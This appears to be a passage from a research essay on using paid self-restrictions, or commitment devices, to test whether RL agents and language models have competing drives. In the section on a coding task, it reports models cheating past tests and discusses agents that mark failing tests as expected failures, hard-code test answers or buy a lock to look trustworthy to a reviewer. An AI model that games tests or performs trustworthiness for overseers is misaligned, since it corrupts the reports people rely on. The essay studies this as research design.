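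The price and timing of the offer also affect demand. Toussaert cites an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues in which 59% of people chose commitment when it was free and almost nobody did at $0.25. The decline was smaller in *Temptation and Commitment in the Laboratory* (Houser, Schunk and colleagues, 2010), in which 88 participants spent two hours counting digits for up to $15. After the first half hour, a screen appeared up to 12 times and let them continue, give up most of their remaining pay to surf the internet, or permanently remove the option to surf. At the first screen, 26.1% removed the option when doing so was free and 14.3% when it cost $1.

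Standard models predict that anyone who wants this commitment will buy it at the first opportunity. About 20% of all participants did, but another 16% waited for a later screen, so a single offer would have missed more than two-fifths of the eventual buyers. With repeated offers, however, a purchase also stopped the screen from appearing, and someone might pay for that alone. Houser and colleagues argue against this explanation because purchases did not become more common as the screens went on. With an artificial agent, the researcher can avoid this problem by showing the same number of screens after a purchase.

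People can also pay for more commitment than they need. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment* (Ek and Samahita, 2019), 289 students in a laboratory experiment bid to remove an internet button from an attention task. A coin toss and a random draw decided whether each bid succeeded, so even the highest bidders had a 50% chance of facing the temptation. Ek and Samahita compared bids with lost earnings and found that 23% of participants had overestimated their need for commitment and fewer than 5% had underestimated it.

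The balance between bidding too much and too little was different in an online version, *Pessimism and Overcommitment* (Ek and Samahita, 2022), where YouTube videos interrupted a transcription task. About 40% of people bid something for commitment. Of those who faced the videos, 19% had bid too much and 48% too little, and the total loss from bidding too little was nearly five times the loss from bidding too much. A purchase shows only that the buyer expected a benefit, so researchers should measure the actual benefit separately.

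In the 2019 experiment, successful bidders paid the price they had stated. If the chance of success rises in proportion to the bid b, and commitment is worth V, a risk-neutral bidder maximises b(V − b) and should bid V/2. It would be better to have successful bidders pay the randomly drawn price, because they would then do best by bidding V.

Demand should also depend on how strict the commitment is. In *Self Control and Commitment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015) gave 1,045 Americans money to divide between an ordinary account and one that restricted withdrawals. When both accounts paid the same interest, people put nearly half of their money into the restricted account, and they put in more when it banned early withdrawals than when it charged a penalty. When the restricted account paid less interest, it still received a quarter of the money. Weak penalties may harm the people who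 choose them. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment on saving, low-income clients set their own penalties for missing a payment, and 55% defaulted and lost money, possibly because they set the penalties too low. The weak-penalty condition would detect this mistake.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a share d of trials reflects real demand and that the agent makes the wrong choice in a share e of all trials, whichever choice is right. The observed purchase rate is

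d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e).

In an example from Carrera and colleagues, real demand of d = 5% and an error rate of e = 10% produce a purchase rate of 14%, and just over two-thirds of those purchases are errors. The purchase rate for removing an unused option estimates e, because real demand for removing it should be zero. Subtracting that rate from the purchase rate for removing SS leaves d(1 − 2e).

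The table shows roughly how many independent trials each of these two conditions needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Error rate e | Real demand 5% | Real demand 20% | Real demand 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 280 | 40 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,030 | 90 | 17 |
| 30% | 8,400 | 550 | 90 |

An error rate of 30% is plausible, since about that share of gym members took the contract to exercise less. Reducing errors, for example by letting the agent practice with the offer, can save more trials than any refinement of the statistics.

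The trials must be independent. A thousand choices by one trained learner provide much evidence about that learner but little about the training method, which has to be tested across separate training runs. For a language model, conversations that use the same prompt tend to produce similar answers. With 20 conversations per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so 1,030 conversations become about 4,900. Using more prompts with fewer conversations each reduces the total needed.

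*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits separate parameters for three kinds of error: imprecise evaluation, a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action, and lapses that follow neither pattern. An agent that tends to repeat its actions may buy again whatever the offer is, so the main comparison should use one offer per episode, with repeated offers in a separate condition.

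### Changes for language models

Hypothetical money and delays have no consequences for a language model, so it can give odd reasons for refusing to wait. One model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested cited the risk of inflation over seven days. Rewards and delays should instead be part of the agent's task. For example, the rewards could be points toward a stated goal, and the delays could be tool calls that the agent must make before receiving the points. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) provides a precedent, since its tests had models earn coins and pay costs inside a small environment.

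A language model may not find any such delay unattractive. In the marshmallow task of Manakina and colleagues, the environment had to announce each passing minute because the model has no sense of time. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran a similar 20-step task 84,540 times with eight models. The agent ended roughly one run in six by taking the small reward early.

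The agents' written reasons depended heavily on the character in the prompt. Craving or impulse was the main reason in 54% of early endings by agents described as children, but in only 19% by those described as elderly, who mostly cited costs and benefits. An agent told that it craves marshmallows might also buy protection from them because that fits the character. The test should therefore use a temptation that the model gives in to without any such description, and it cannot proceed if the researcher can't find one.

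Memory is a second difficulty. The model that faces the temptation may see the whole conversation, including the offer, or start afresh with only a summary of the task. If it sees the conversation, having accepted or refused the offer could change its later choice. The sentence about pressure that Ozer and Nti used, for example, had a much larger effect in a follow-up than in a fresh conversation. Starting afresh avoids this influence but gives the agent at P less reason to treat the later choice as its own, so researchers should run both versions.

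The agent at P also needs a way to know what will happen at C. A reinforcement learner gets this from experience, but a language model with fixed weights does not learn between conversations. The researcher could give some agents an accurate record of choices by earlier copies and others no record. If agents made the purchase only when they had the record, that would show they can use evidence about themselves. An agent that made the purchase without the record would have to foresee its own behaviour.

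The wording of the offer could determine the result. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), language-model agents voted on rules that could remove one of them from a shared environment. They volunteered for their own removal 91% of the time with one added sentence and 2.5% of the time with another. Mentioning temptation or self-control in the offer strongly hints at what a thoughtful agent would do. Neutral labels such as "setting A" are better, and the researcher should also test wordings that encourage buying and wordings that discourage it, to measure how much the purchase rate changes.

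Asking the model to state the most it would pay is also risky. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various items, and what payment would make that person indifferent to swapping one item for another. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging for someone else, but it is still safer to make the agent real offers at randomly chosen prices and record whether it accepts.

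Finally, the environment must enforce the restriction. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise to do something after their current turn ends, when nothing in their setup can carry it out. Similarly, a language model that writes "I will not edit this file" can still edit it unless the environment blocks the edit.

### What researchers have tested so far

Studies that give commitment devices to language-model agents use multiplayer games. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let agents based on GPT-4 propose contracts under which a player who defected or took too much would transfer some reward to the rest. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better by cooperating, the contracts tripled the players' total reward. They raised it by 40% in a game where players contribute to a common fund and by about 33% in Harvest, where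 picking too many apples slows their regrowth. Each condition had only five or ten runs.

Each of these agents accepted a possible penalty because the others accepted it too, not to protect itself from its own later preferences. The same reasoning applies to the binding legal contracts in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), where the prompt tells a model that the other party has already committed itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes commitment devices for dealings between agents and notes that a user might get around such a device by shutting the agent down.

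The marshmallow studies, by contrast, test an agent against a temptation of its own but do not let it remove the small reward in advance. Five differently worded searches of the preprint literature, the latest in December 2026, found no test in which a language-model agent could pay to restrict its own later choices without another player involved. The searches did not cover forums or the rest of the web, where someone may have posted an informal test.

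### A coding task with read-only tests

Programming tasks offer a realistic temptation to cheat, since several of the models Ozer and Nti studied cheated to get past a test. A restriction the agent can pay for is also easy to build, because an operating system can make a file read-only.

Suppose an agent works on a program in stages, and one of the tests fails after about 40 tool calls. The agent can mark the test as "expected to fail" in the test file, which ends the task at once and earns 10 points, or it can repair the program, which takes about 20 more tool calls and earns 20 points. Under the instructions, the agent's goal is to earn points, and either choice is allowed. At the start, the agent can pay to make the test file read-only for the rest of the run.

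The procedure follows the one for reinforcement learners. The researcher first runs the task without the offer and counts how often the agent takes the 10 points. In other runs, the agent makes a binding choice between the two endings before it begins. If the agent chooses the repair at the start but often takes the quick ending later, the researcher adds the offer at prices of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, and asks the agent to predict what another copy would do without the lock. The instructions warn that the lock may fail. In some runs it does, and the agent gets its points back.

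The lock must block every easy version of the shortcut. A read-only test file does little to keep the agent from the shortcut if it can still write a program that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Adding hidden tests that give such a program no points would solve this.

The control arms carry over directly:

- Making the program file read-only blocks the repair and leaves only the quick ending.
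- Making the licence file read-only removes an option that the agent has no reason to use.
- In some runs the test file is read-only from the start, at random and at no cost.
- In others it starts read-only and the agent can pay for permission to edit it.

The licence file is especially important because developers may have taught the model to limit its own access. Security engineers recommend giving a program only the permissions it needs, a rule called least privilege. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested agents that could choose between ordinary tools and more powerful ones that the task did not require. Combining tool labels with an instruction to follow the rule raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool by up to 32.4 percentage points. An agent that applies this rule may lock the test file without expecting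 to be tempted, but it should then pay to lock the licence file too.

The agent may also buy the lock to look trustworthy. To test for this, the researcher can tell some agents that a reviewer will see their settings and tell others that the score depends only on the points. If mainly the first group buys the lock, those agents are probably trying to influence the reviewer.

The price also needs a benchmark. Suppose the agent takes the quick ending in 30% of unrestricted runs, earning 10 points instead of 20 each time. The lock then raises its average score by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. An agent that maximizes expected points and estimates this rate correctly should pay up to 3, whether it treats the quick endings as mistakes or as a change of preference. Offering the lock closer to the failing test helps separate these cases, as it did for the reinforcement learner. An agent guarding against mistakes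 should still buy the lock just before the test fails, but one whose preference has already reversed should not.

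## Deciding what a paid restriction shows about competing drives

Suppose a coding agent pays 3 points to lock the test file but won't pay anything to lock the licence file. The agent is selective about which restrictions it buys, but competing drives are only one of several possible reasons. The table gives a prediction and a test for each reason.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
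| Protection against slips | The price follows the slip rate | Make the agent's actions less random |
| One goal with a non-exponential discount curve | Demand depends on delay and is zero just before the choice | Change a cue while keeping the delay fixed |
| Several drives with different horizons | Demand depends on which drives will be active at the choice | Weaken one drive |
| A cost of facing temptation | The agent pays even if it would have resisted | Withhold the restriction at random and watch the choice |
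| A planner restraining an impulsive doer | Only the planner pays | Offer to remove LL while the temptation is active |
| Strategic commitment | The agent pays only if someone can predict or react | Remove the other party |
| Imitation of human text | The agent pays where people in stories would | Use options that tempt the model but not people, and the reverse |
| Compliance with the experimenter | Demand follows hints in the wording | Reverse the hint |

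### An agent that expects to slip

A single-goal agent can have a good reason to restrict itself. Suppose it always prefers 50 units to 10, ignoring discounting, but expects to take the 10 by mistake one time in ten. With both options open, it expects 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 units. With the 10 removed, it gets 50, so it should give up as many as 4 units for the restriction. An agent with two drives, one of which takes control one time in ten and chooses the 10, would gain the same 4 units from the restriction. Mistakes by a single-goal agent are hard to rule out as the explanation because nearly every trained agent makes some.

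In "whisky and gold", a gridworld from *AI Safety Gridworlds* by Leike and colleagues (2017), a reinforcement learning agent earns 50 for reaching the gold and 5 for drinking a flask of whisky on the way. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves at random most of the time. Suppose this lowers its chance of reaching the gold before time runs out from 100% to 60%. Drinking then reduces the expected reward from the gold by 0.4 × 50 = 20 and adds only 5, so an agent that only maximizes reward should walk around the whisky. An observer might describe this as giving up a pleasure to protect a long-term goal from a weaker later self, though the agent has one goal and no preference reversal.

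Whether a learner avoids the whisky should depend on its update rule, as it did for precommitment. If the rule evaluates the policy the learner actually follows, the estimated value of drinking will reflect the reward lost to later random moves. A standard Q-learner calculates values as if it will take the best actions later, so its estimate leaves out that loss and it should drink. A researcher could turn the gridworld into a test of commitment by putting the whisky behind a gate that the agent can close by giving up some reward.

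Changing the amount of randomness helps separate slips from drives. In the example with 50 and 10 units, the highest price is 40 times the slip rate, so it should fall from 4 to 2 when the slip rate falls from 10% to 5%. For a language model, the researcher can lower the sampling temperature. If the model takes the 10 because of sampling noise, it should then do so less often and eventually stop. If a drive makes the 10 the top-scoring option in certain contexts, the model should take it more reliably in those contexts.

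### A slip or a cost of resisting?

An agent that always chooses the larger reward can also pay 4 to remove the smaller one. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, it pays to avoid the effort of resisting temptation. Suppose the larger reward is worth 50 and the smaller one 10 when each is the only option, and the smaller one is more tempting by 4. With both available, the agent still takes the larger reward every time, but the effort of resisting takes away 4, so having both options is worth 46.

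The two explanations are closely related mathematically. In *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, Dekel and Lipman (2012) proved that for every agent with such a cost of resisting, there is an agent without one that ranks all sets of options the same way. The second agent is unsure how strongly its later self will feel the temptation. The later self picks the option with the highest v + A·u, where v is the temptation value, u is the commitment value, and A is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Here it takes the smaller reward when 4 + 10A > 50A, or when A is below 0.1. It therefore gives in one time in ten, and having both options is again worth 46.

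In the lunch example from the start, the agent that always resisted the hamburger would pay 3 to have it removed, and so would an agent that gave in half the time. Measuring the price more precisely or offering more menus would not tell them apart. But Dekel and Lipman also show that an agent's choices from menus, combined with its choices between menus, can separate the two models. The researcher can observe choices from menus by withholding the restriction in some runs after the agent buys it. If an agent slips one time in ten, the chance of seeing no slips in 29 such runs is 0.9^29, or just under 5%. About 30 runs without a slip would therefore be good evidence that the agent paid for some reason other than to prevent slips.

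Toussaert's experiment on people supports the explanation that they restrict their options because resisting temptation takes effort, rather than because they fear giving in. Among participants whose menu rankings fitted this explanation, only one read the tempting story when given the choice, compared with over 20% of the others. Virtually everyone with those rankings had predicted that they would resist, whereas someone worried about giving in should have predicted some chance of doing so.

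Studer, Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing computational models. In one task, men chose between a small reward that needed no effort and a larger one that required two, four or six squeezes of a hand grip. On half of the trials, they could remove the small reward first. In one model, they did this to prevent failures of willpower. In the other, an available alternative lowers a person's motivation to do what they already prefer, so removing it raises their motivation. The men's decisions fitted the motivation model, not the willpower model. Because removing the reward was free, the study doesn't show how much the extra motivation was worth to them. A similar analysis of artificial agents could check whether they buy the restriction mainly in conditions where they often lapse or also where they almost never do.

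Evidence that resisting temptation lowers an agent's utility has to come from agents that sometimes resist. Gul and Pesendorfer show that when resisting would lower utility too much to ever be worthwhile, their agent always gives in and behaves exactly as it would in Strotz's model of changing preferences.

Adding a second temptation is another test. Suppose each of two shortcuts is worth 10 and makes the agent lapse in a different tenth of runs, and the agent earns 50 when it doesn't lapse. With either shortcut alone, it expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 46. With both, it lapses in a fifth of runs and expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, only the most tempting available option matters, so two equally tempting shortcuts are no harder to resist than one and the value stays at 46. A lower value with both shortcuts would suggest more than one source of lapses, but it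 wouldn't establish more than one drive, because a second shortcut also gives an error-prone agent another way to go wrong.

### A planner and a doer

Shefrin and Thaler modelled a person as a far-sighted planner and a series of doers who each care only about the present. This is a theory of conflict within one agent, so evidence for it would support part of what shard theorists believe. But in their model the same side always plans, while shard theory allows any sufficiently developed drive to plan.

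A researcher could separate these possibilities by reversing the offer. Suppose a cue activates the drive toward SS now but will be gone when the agent chooses, and the agent can pay to remove LL. If the SS drive can plan, the agent should be willing to pay, because it would otherwise choose LL once the cue is gone. If the drive is a doer that cares only about the present, the agent should not pay. An agent with a single hyperbolic goal would also have no reason to pay, since an uninformative cue doesn't change the delays.

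Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's dual-self model describes a similar conflict. Dekel and Lipman discuss related models in which a more tempting menu makes each unit of resistance harder. The agent picks the option with the highest u + c·v, where c rises with the temptation value of the most tempting option available.

In the lunch example, the vegetarian dish had u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger had u = 4 and v = 3. If c = 1, the agent picks the vegetarian dish, which scores 10 to the hamburger's 7. Now add a cake with u = −20 and v = 6, and suppose this raises c to 3. The vegetarian dish still scores 10, but the hamburger now scores 4 + 9 = 13 and the cake −2, so the agent switches to the hamburger even though it doesn't eat the cake. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, c stays at 1, so the cake doesn't change the choice. Language models sometimes respond to any added option, so the researcher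 should also try adding one that is neither attractive nor tempting.

### Predictors, stories and hints

An agent may restrict its own options in order to influence someone who is predicting its behaviour. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. An agent using it imagines changing its action while everything except those effects stays fixed (Topper, 2020, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*).

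An agent that judges its options only by what they cause has a reason to bind itself in Newcomb's problem. One box visibly contains $1,000. A second, closed box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Once the prediction has been made, taking both boxes can't change what is inside, so the agent takes both. The predictor expects this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. But if the agent can bind itself to take only the closed box before the prediction, doing so causes the predictor to fill it. The agent should then pay up to $999,000 to remove its option of taking both, even though it has one goal and makes no mistakes.

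The agent should pay nothing for the same restriction after the prediction. A researcher can therefore offer the restriction both before and after the other party has acted, or leave the other party out. In the coding task, for example, a supervisor might assign valuable work only to agents it expects not to take the quick ending. An agent that wants this work has a reason to buy the lock, and that reason disappears if the work is assigned at random.

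A language model may also buy a restriction because people in its training text do. Kurth-Nelson and Redish mention people flushing cigarettes down the toilet, putting ice cream out of sight and joining "Christmas clubs", which kept savings locked up until the holidays. A model that learned this pattern might pay to avoid sweets or gambling even though neither has ever tempted it. A researcher can test for this with one option that tempts people but that the model reliably refuses, and another that the model often takes but that rarely appears in stories about self-control, such as marking a failing test as an expected failure. The model should buy more restrictions on the first option if it is imitating people, and more on the second if it is responding accurately to its own lapses.

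If the model buys the lock only to comply with the prompt, its purchases should vary with the wording. If it mostly stops buying after a hint that careful agents decline the lock, the original purchases are weak evidence about its preferences. Purchases are better evidence of a real conflict over time if they continue under neutral wording, with unfamiliar temptations and no predictor.

### Why choices over delay cannot count the drives

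Even a real conflict over time does not show how many drives an agent has. One agent might have a single goal and discount hyperbolically with k = 1 per day. Another might have many drives toward the same reward, each discounting exponentially at its own rate, and act on their weighted average. A hyperbola is a weighted average of exponentials, so with suitable weights the two agents assign the same value to every sequence of rewards.

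In the example with 40 units on day 10 and 100 units on day 13, both agents switch to SS on day 9, and if they foresee this, both will pay the same 3.5 units on day 0 to prevent it. Changing the amounts, dates or prices can't distinguish them, because their choices depend only on values that are always equal for the two agents. More data would improve the estimate of the curve but wouldn't show what produces it.

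Some delay data can rule out this kind of mixture. If the weights are fixed and positive, the mixture's discount factor per step can rise with delay but never fall, because patient drives dominate the average at long delays. Such a mixture can make an agent switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as the rewards approach, but not the reverse.

Some people seem to become less patient when both payments are further away. Zhang and Greiner (2020), in *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, asked 87 people how many weeks they would wait for a larger payment, starting from an earlier date and then from a later one. Depending on the amounts, 33% to 37% would wait longer from the later date, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, but 29% to 33% would wait less time. Noise could explain some of these shorter waits. Neither a fixed mixture of exponential drives nor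 a single hyperbolic goal can explain any that are not noise.

A mixture of discount factors may be only a way to calculate a discount curve. In the network with many value heads, every head learned from the same reward and always had the same weight, whereas the drives in shard theory favour different outcomes and depend on context. Useful evidence for competing drives would show that an agent's supposed parts can act or change separately.

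### Evidence that could separate them

Competing drives may show up in how an agent discounts different kinds of reward. Suppose one drive discounts gems exponentially with γ = 0.8, and another discounts coins exponentially with γ = 0.98. The agent can have either a gem worth 60 or a coin worth 50 that comes five steps later. Two steps before the gem is available, the discounted values are 38.4 for the gem and 43.4 for the coin, so the agent prefers the coin. Once the gem is available, the values are 60 and 45.2, so the agent takes the gem.

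This agent never reverses a choice between two gems or between two coins. An agent that applied one hyperbolic curve to all its rewards would reverse some of those choices too. The researcher should estimate a separate discount curve for each kind of reward, then check whether the two curves predict the agent's choices between a gem and a coin.

Even an agent with one goal would learn to discount gems more steeply than coins if gems often disappeared during training and coins didn't, so the two hazard rates should be equal throughout training. If the agent still discounts gems and coins at different rates, it could have one goal with a separate discount factor for each kind of reward. The difference would rule out a single discount curve for all rewards, but we would need further evidence to show that two drives can influence the agent separately.

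Cues could contribute to preference reversals. Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe how a reversal might arise either from one learning system with many discount rates or from an interaction between systems. In one version of the second explanation, a deliberate system discounts exponentially and prefers the larger, later reward (LL), but the sight of an immediate reward triggers an automatic approach reaction that adds value to the smaller, sooner one (SS).

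Suppose LL is 50 units after ten steps and the deliberate system has γ = 0.95. At the choice, LL is worth 29.9 and SS is worth 20, so the agent waits. If a cue raises the value of SS by 15, to 35, the agent takes SS even though the delay is the same. One step before the choice, with the cue still hidden, the deliberate system should pay up to 0.95 × 9.9 = 9.4 units to remove SS. A hyperbolic agent that will prefer SS at the choice usually prefers it one step earlier too, so it has no reason to pay at that point.

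The cue must carry no information about the reward. If a coloured light appeared in training only when SS was unusually large, a single-goal agent would be right to respond to it. The researcher can avoid this by showing the light equally often with every amount and delay. In the coding task, the instructions could always state that the quick ending exists, while only some runs display the command for it next to the failing test. If the display changes what the agent chooses, the agent should also give up more for the lock when it knows the command will appear.

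Weakening one drive would give the most direct evidence. Suppose an agent takes SS in 60% of unrestricted runs and, at the time of the offer, values LL at 5 units more than SS. It should sacrifice at most 0.6 × 5 = 3 units for the restriction. The table uses invented numbers to show how this maximum might change.

| Change to the agent | Share of runs with SS | Extra value of LL at the offer | Highest price |
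|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Weaken the drive toward SS | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| Weaken the drive toward LL | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Strengthen the drive toward SS, which is inactive at the offer | 90% | 5 | 4.5 |

Weakening either drive lowers the price the agent will pay for the restriction by about the same amount. If the weakened drive is the one the restriction holds back, the agent rarely needs the restriction; if it is the one the restriction protects, the agent places little value on that protection. The researcher therefore has to predict how the intervention will change both the price and the agent's choice when it is unrestricted. Any intervention might also make the agent less willing to buy things in general, so a control should apply an equally large change in a random direction.

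It also matters which rewards the intervention affects. If it weakens a drive toward gems, the agent's patience for coins should stay about the same, whereas changing one general discount rate should affect its patience for both. Steering has shifted a language model toward or away from long-term answers, but nobody has checked whether it changes how much reward a model will give up for a restriction.

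Research on the brain faces a similar problem. Kurth-Nelson and Redish cite evidence that raising serotonin favours the more patient components of choice, and they predict that this should increase precommitment. They also discuss a study in which training working memory made people less impulsive. Researchers did not know whether the training had strengthened patient systems, weakened impatient ones or changed how the two interacted. They also did not know how it affected precommitment.

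### What a refusal means

An agent with competing drives may not want to restrict itself. If it is naive, it doesn't expect the drive for the smaller-sooner (SS) reward to determine its choice. If that drive is already active when the agent is offered the restriction, the agent doesn't want the SS option removed.

The drives may also have reached a settlement. Shard theory's proponents expect a reflective agent's drives to bargain and eventually to act much like a single utility function. The agent might pursue LL in most situations and take SS when little is at stake, so neither drive would gain much from a restriction. Testing copies saved at different stages of training would help detect such a settlement. Commitment-seeking might rise and then disappear if the drives settled during training, but it should show no such rise in an agent that never had competing drives.

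An agent that expects to lapse can still refuse a free restriction if it is uncertain which rewards will be available. Suppose the earlier agent, which gains 4 units from removing its slips, faces a probability q that the 50 units will be unavailable, and will learn whether they are before it chooses. If they are unavailable, it will want the 10 units, which the restriction has removed. The restriction is therefore worth 4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q, which is negative when q is above about 29%.

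Human experiments confirm that people often refuse commitments and that these refusals are hard to interpret. Zhang and Greiner tailored each offer to the participant's measured inconsistency. A sophisticated person should always have accepted a free and strict commitment, but only 16% to 31% of the inconsistent participants did. When the commitment cost $2, the share fell to between 3% and 7%. Neither measured inconsistency nor performance on a working memory test reliably predicted who would accept.

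Another offer in the same experiment combined commitment with a payment that came three days sooner, so both naive and sophisticated people should have accepted it. Only 44% to 55% of the inconsistent participants did. The rest may have wanted to keep their options open, misunderstood the offer or answered carelessly, but their refusals cannot show that they were naive.

In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) tested whether people would pay for commitment and for flexibility. Participants chose between a $5 coffee voucher and a $7 voucher that required them to let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could decide immediately or a week later, after receiving more information, and the voucher arrived on the same date either way. When deciding immediately cost $1, 12 of 120 people (10%) paid to take the private voucher. When waiting cost $1, 17 of 118 (14.4%)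 paid to wait.

From these and other comparisons, Cofone concludes that uncertainty about the risks explains people's choices better than temptation does. The difference between 10% and 14.4% is too small to establish this by itself. When deciding immediately cost $1, another 35 people paid to take the voucher that published their details. They can't have been protecting themselves from the temptation to disclose, so they may have just wanted to avoid another email. Some of the 12 who took the private voucher may have had the same reason. A test on artificial agents should include both prices and let the agent commit early to either option.

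### How far a result should move belief

Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% belief that an agent has competing drives. All the probabilities in this example are assumptions. In a simple test, 30% of agents with competing drives buy the restriction and 15% of other agents do. After a purchase, Bayes' rule gives

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.33.

After a refusal, the probability is 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.85) = 0.17.

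Now suppose the test includes the controls for slips, hints, imitation and predictors, and counts a purchase only if the agent passes all of them. Suppose also that 25% of agents with competing drives pass, compared with 3% of other agents.

| Test | Before | After a purchase | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20% | 33% | 17% |
| With controls | 20% | 68% | 16% |

The controls make a purchase much more informative but barely change the effect of a refusal, because most agents with competing drives refuse in either test. The 68% depends heavily on the assumption that few single-goal agents discount hyperbolically and foresee their reversals. If such agents raised the share of single-goal agents that buy the restriction from 3% to 8%, a purchase would move the belief that an agent has competing drives only to 44%.

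Those single-goal agents and an equivalent mixture of exponential drives are equally likely to buy the restriction, so neither a purchase nor a refusal changes their relative probability. Telling them apart requires evidence from cues, different kinds of reward or interventions.

### Can shard theory make precise predictions?

Proponents of shard theory argue that it rules out some possibilities because it ties each drive to past rewards. For example, they say the theory gives no reason to expect tall sunflowers to make people timid, because people have not been rewarded for timidity near sunflowers. They also acknowledge difficulties, including an experiment on sunk costs in pigeons that seems to contradict their account and a gap in their explanation of preference reversals over time.

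Critics reply that in most of the examples, the theory explains behaviour that people already knew about. Nobody has a full record of the rewards in a person's life, so it is easy to imagine a history that fits the behaviour. One critic asked whether the theory predicts anything we wouldn't expect from any neural network, since networks often learn to respond to context. Others wanted a definition precise enough to identify a drive inside a network and follow it during training. Another critic thought most of the theory's true claims had already appeared in work on predictive processing and on the mind as a group of agents.

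The objection about unknown histories is much weaker for artificial agents, because researchers can record their training completely. For example, they could reward an agent for taking SS in blue rooms and for waiting for LL in green rooms, then give it the same choice in both. Shard theory predicts more SS choices in the blue room. This result alone would not answer the critic, because an ordinary network could learn to link each colour with a choice without having anything worth calling a drive.

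The theory's more distinctive prediction is about planning, as in the example of the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. While in a green room, an agent that can plan should pay to avoid a later choice in a blue room, and pay less or nothing to avoid the same choice in another green room. The price should fall if researchers weaken the drive toward SS. A refusal to pay would count against the prediction if the agent chooses differently in the two rooms, foresees this, prefers LL at the time of the offer and has no reason to keep its options open. But the theory does not yet predict how large the price should be, or how much training an agent needs before its drives can plan. Unless its proponents specify in advance how to recognise a drive that can plan, they could explain a refusal by saying that the drives could not yet do so.
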